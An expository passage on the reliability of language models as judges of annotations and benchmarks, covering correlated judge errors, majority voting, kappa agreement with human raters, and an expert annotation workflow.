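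In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. People had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

A majority vote of all 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Voting amplifies the voters' usual tendency, so it lets more bad comments through when most voters would accept them. If each model had independently rejected a quarter of the invalid comments, a majority would have rejected about 4%. The higher actual figure suggests that the models tended to catch and miss the same invalid comments.

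Rejecting a comment when at least four models judged it invalid worked better, catching 30.9% of invalid comments while accepting 95.5% of valid ones. Jain and colleagues also used human labels to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepted or rejected a comment, then corrected the totals for those errors. With this correction, their estimates of the valid share of a model's feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. The correction adjusts a model's overall score but does not identify which comments are wrong. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges.

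The best models of 2026 are much stronger than those 14, but their agreement with each other can still be a poor guide to their agreement with people. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two sets of human raters and five models whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 research questions, most of them generated automatically. Kappa was 0.60 between the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 0.21 between each of them and a professional annotation team.

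The two human raters agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.17. One of them was not an expert and was much more willing to call a question answered, so two experts might have agreed more. Mao concludes that the categories were too vague. If a model had settled the raters' disputes, the labels would have been consistent but would have reflected the model's interpretation of those categories. Mao recommends that benchmark builders show that humans agree well enough with one another before scoring any judge against human labels.

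A Karolinska Institutet (2026) interview about MEDLEY, a medical system that compares the outputs of several models, argues that agreement between independent models with different training backgrounds is real evidence. That is true if the models' mistakes are independent, but different developers and training data do not guarantee this independence. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different companies and still agreed with each other far more than with the professional team.

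Models may be more useful as additional voters alongside people. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases with known diagnoses. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. One would expect this if doctors and models tend to make different mistakes.

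A model should not settle disagreements between annotators in a benchmark that will score that model, or a closely related one, as a critic. Suppose the earlier critic, which catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences, decides the 140 sentences on which A and B disagree. It would get an F1 of 0.79 against the resulting labels. Another critic that was equally accurate but made independent mistakes would get 0.74, because the first critic's mistakes on the disputed sentences would be in the labels.

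### Ordering the steps

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a workflow for expert annotation used to develop AI models for law, tax and journalism. The team first checks the written instructions for problems such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases. Experts then independently label a small trial batch, chosen to include difficult cases, and discuss their disagreements so the team can improve the instructions.

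The experts label the full set only after that, again independently. The team measures their agreement and sends the disputed items back to them for discussion. If two annotators remain deadlocked, the team asks a neutral expert to decide. Chen and colleagues advise against settling disputes by majority vote. They say the workflow has been effective in practice, but they do not report an experiment comparing it with voting.

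Discussing the trial batch first lets experts discover that they are using different rules, as the retina specialists did, before the difference affects thousands of labels. Measuring agreement on the full set before the second discussion avoids mistaking consensus within the group for reliability. The measured agreement may still be somewhat high, because experts who discussed the trial batch may have adopted standards that an outsider reading the same instructions would not.

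A benchmark builder could check this by having one or two experts who took no part in the discussions use the final instructions to label a random sample of all the items. Their agreement with the finished labels would show whether the instructions work for other people. Because the sample would include items nobody had disputed, it could also reveal some flaws that the original annotators all missed.
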